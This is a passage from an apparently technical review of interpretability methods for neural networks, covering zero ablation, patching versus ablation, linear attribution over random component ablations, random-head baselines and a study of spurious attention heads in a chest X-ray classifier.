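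Zero ablation also gives little control over the dose. Suppose a core neuron has a value of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false version. Setting it to the midpoint, 4, would remove the signal. Setting it to zero is a dose of −4 for the true statement, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. For the false statement, it is a dose of +4, which makes the normal signal four times as strong. The same ablation therefore pushes the answer on the true statement towards an error and the answer on the false statement further towards the right label.

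The evidence for a single explanation of self-repair is still limited. Apart from the GPT-2 test, it comes from one task and from components that Ahmad and colleagues chose for promoting or suppressing words such as "true" and "lie". The straight-line relationship also holds only between doses of −1 and +1. Within that range, a researcher could find a counterweight by weakening the core slightly, instead of removing it and waiting for a backup to appear.

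### Why a patch can disagree with an ablation

Patching and ablation can disagree about a component even when there is no self-repair. Khemais proved that, in networks whose components' contributions add up, ablating a head removes its contribution on one text, while patching it changes the score by the difference between its contributions on that text and on a donor text, which supplies the activations. The two changes differ by the head's contribution on the donor text, so they agree only if that contribution is zero. The proof covers any number of redundant heads from two upwards, and each can look decisive when patched and dispensable when ablated.

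This suggests choosing a donor text on which the head's output should be near zero. If a head responds only to Clara Voss's name, patching in its output from the same review with a neutral name should have nearly the same direct effect as zeroing the head. A difference between the two effects would mean that the head also contributes something on the neutral text.

Removing a head also changes the input to the MLP layer that follows it, so real transformers are not fully additive. Khemais measured this interaction in 39 ablations of small transformers. The additive theory predicted the result less accurately when the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

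### Scoring many components together

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, avoid choosing pairs or sets in advance by switching off many random sets. For each example, they repeatedly ablate 5% or 10% of the components and record the margin, which is the right label's score minus the highest wrong label's. They then fit the linear model

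margin ≈ b + w(1)·k(1) + w(2)·k(2) + … + w(N)·k(N)

where k(i) is 1 if component i is on and 0 if it is off. The weight w(i) estimates what the component adds to the margin on average, with various others missing.

The weights were tested by using them to predict the effects of ablating sets of components that had not been used for the fit. For an image classifier with 22,720 components, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the real effects. Predictions made by adding up the effects of ablating the components one at a time had an average correlation of 0.34.

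The weights can also guide the removal of shortcuts. Shah and colleagues looked for components that lower the margin more on a group of images the model classifies poorly than on others. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually predicts the type of bird, ablating 210 components raised accuracy in the worst group from 64% to 83% without lowering average accuracy. In CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, ablating 26 components raised worst-group accuracy from 47% to 85% but lowered overall accuracy by 5 points. Each search needed only 20 training images per group, but it also required group labels, which identify where the shortcut fails.

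A linear model can still badly underestimate the loss from removing both Voss heads. If each random set contains 5% of the components, B is missing in about 5% of the sets. Removing A causes a loss of 4 points in those sets and no loss in the rest, so A gets a weight of about 4 × 0.05, or 0.2, and B gets the same. The model therefore predicts a loss of 0.4 points from removing both heads, when the actual loss is 4. Ablating half of the components at a time would give each head a weight of 2 and predict the joint loss correctly, but few networks would still work with half their components missing.

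The method also takes a lot of computation, since Shah and colleagues used between 50,000 and 200,000 random ablations for each model. It has the usual problem with zero ablation. They found that the weights also predict the effects of ablations in two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2, but they tested removing shortcuts only in image classifiers.

### Random heads as a yardstick

Whichever method selects the components, a researcher needs to compare ablating them with ablating random heads. The random heads should match the selected ones in number and depth, because removing early heads can do quite different damage from removing late ones. Alam ablated a random head from the same layer in place of each selected one, and repeated this ten times per model. After Alam excluded sets that damaged too many answers, unfairness ranged from 64% to 100% in Qwen and from 60% to 89% in Llama. Without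 ablation, unfairness was 76% in Qwen and 71% in Llama, so a single random set could have made ablation look either helpful or harmful.

Given this spread, the ten-point rise that Han and colleagues saw in Llama after masking random heads is unremarkable. Masking their selected heads produced falls of 21 and 29 points on single-message questions, larger than any fall from Alam's random sets. Chance in the choice of heads is therefore unlikely to explain these falls, although damaged or evasive answers still could.

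Ten random sets are also too few for a strict test. If the selected heads were no different from random ones, they would still have a 1 in 11 chance of producing the largest effect. With five sets the chance would be 1 in 6, and lowering it to 1 in 20 takes 19 sets.

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, compared groups of heads that tend to attend to the same inputs with five random sets of heads. In one model, ablating a group of five heads raised the loss by 1.85, while ablating random heads from the same layer raised it by 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.69. In another test, the five random sets differed so little that the group's effect was 36 standard deviations above their average. Xu considers that figure inflated and recommends also checking accuracy and the correct answer's score.

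One group of heads passed a careful statistical test for shared activity, yet ablating it lowered the loss. Xu counts this as a failure because the aim was to find heads that support the model's predictions. In a search for shortcuts, such a group would be worth investigating, provided that ablating matched random groups does not lower the loss as much.

### Three heads in a chest X-ray classifier

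An ablation that has no specific effect is hard to interpret, as a study of images shows. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) were concerned that models might diagnose chest X-rays from the hospital text printed in a corner. They found a head that attended more to the corner than to the lungs in 123 of 200 images. When they painted over the text, the head's attention to the lungs increased in those 123 images but not in the other 77.

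They then zeroed this head and two others in a classifier trained on X-rays. The predicted diagnosis changed in 9.8% of the affected images and 11.7% of the ordinary ones, a difference chance could easily explain (p = 0.53). Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the text must also influence the model through other heads, and that testing a model's outputs cannot detect this influence.

The result is consistent with redundancy, but also with a classifier that does not use the text at all. The attention experiments show what the head attends to, not whether the diagnosis depends on it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose the other two heads only because their attention was narrowly focused, which gave little reason to expect those heads to carry the text. They also identified the heads in a model trained on everyday photographs, then ablated the same positions in a separately fine-tuned classifier. They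 report no comparison with random heads.

Painting over the text and checking whether the classifier's diagnosis changes would be a better place to start.
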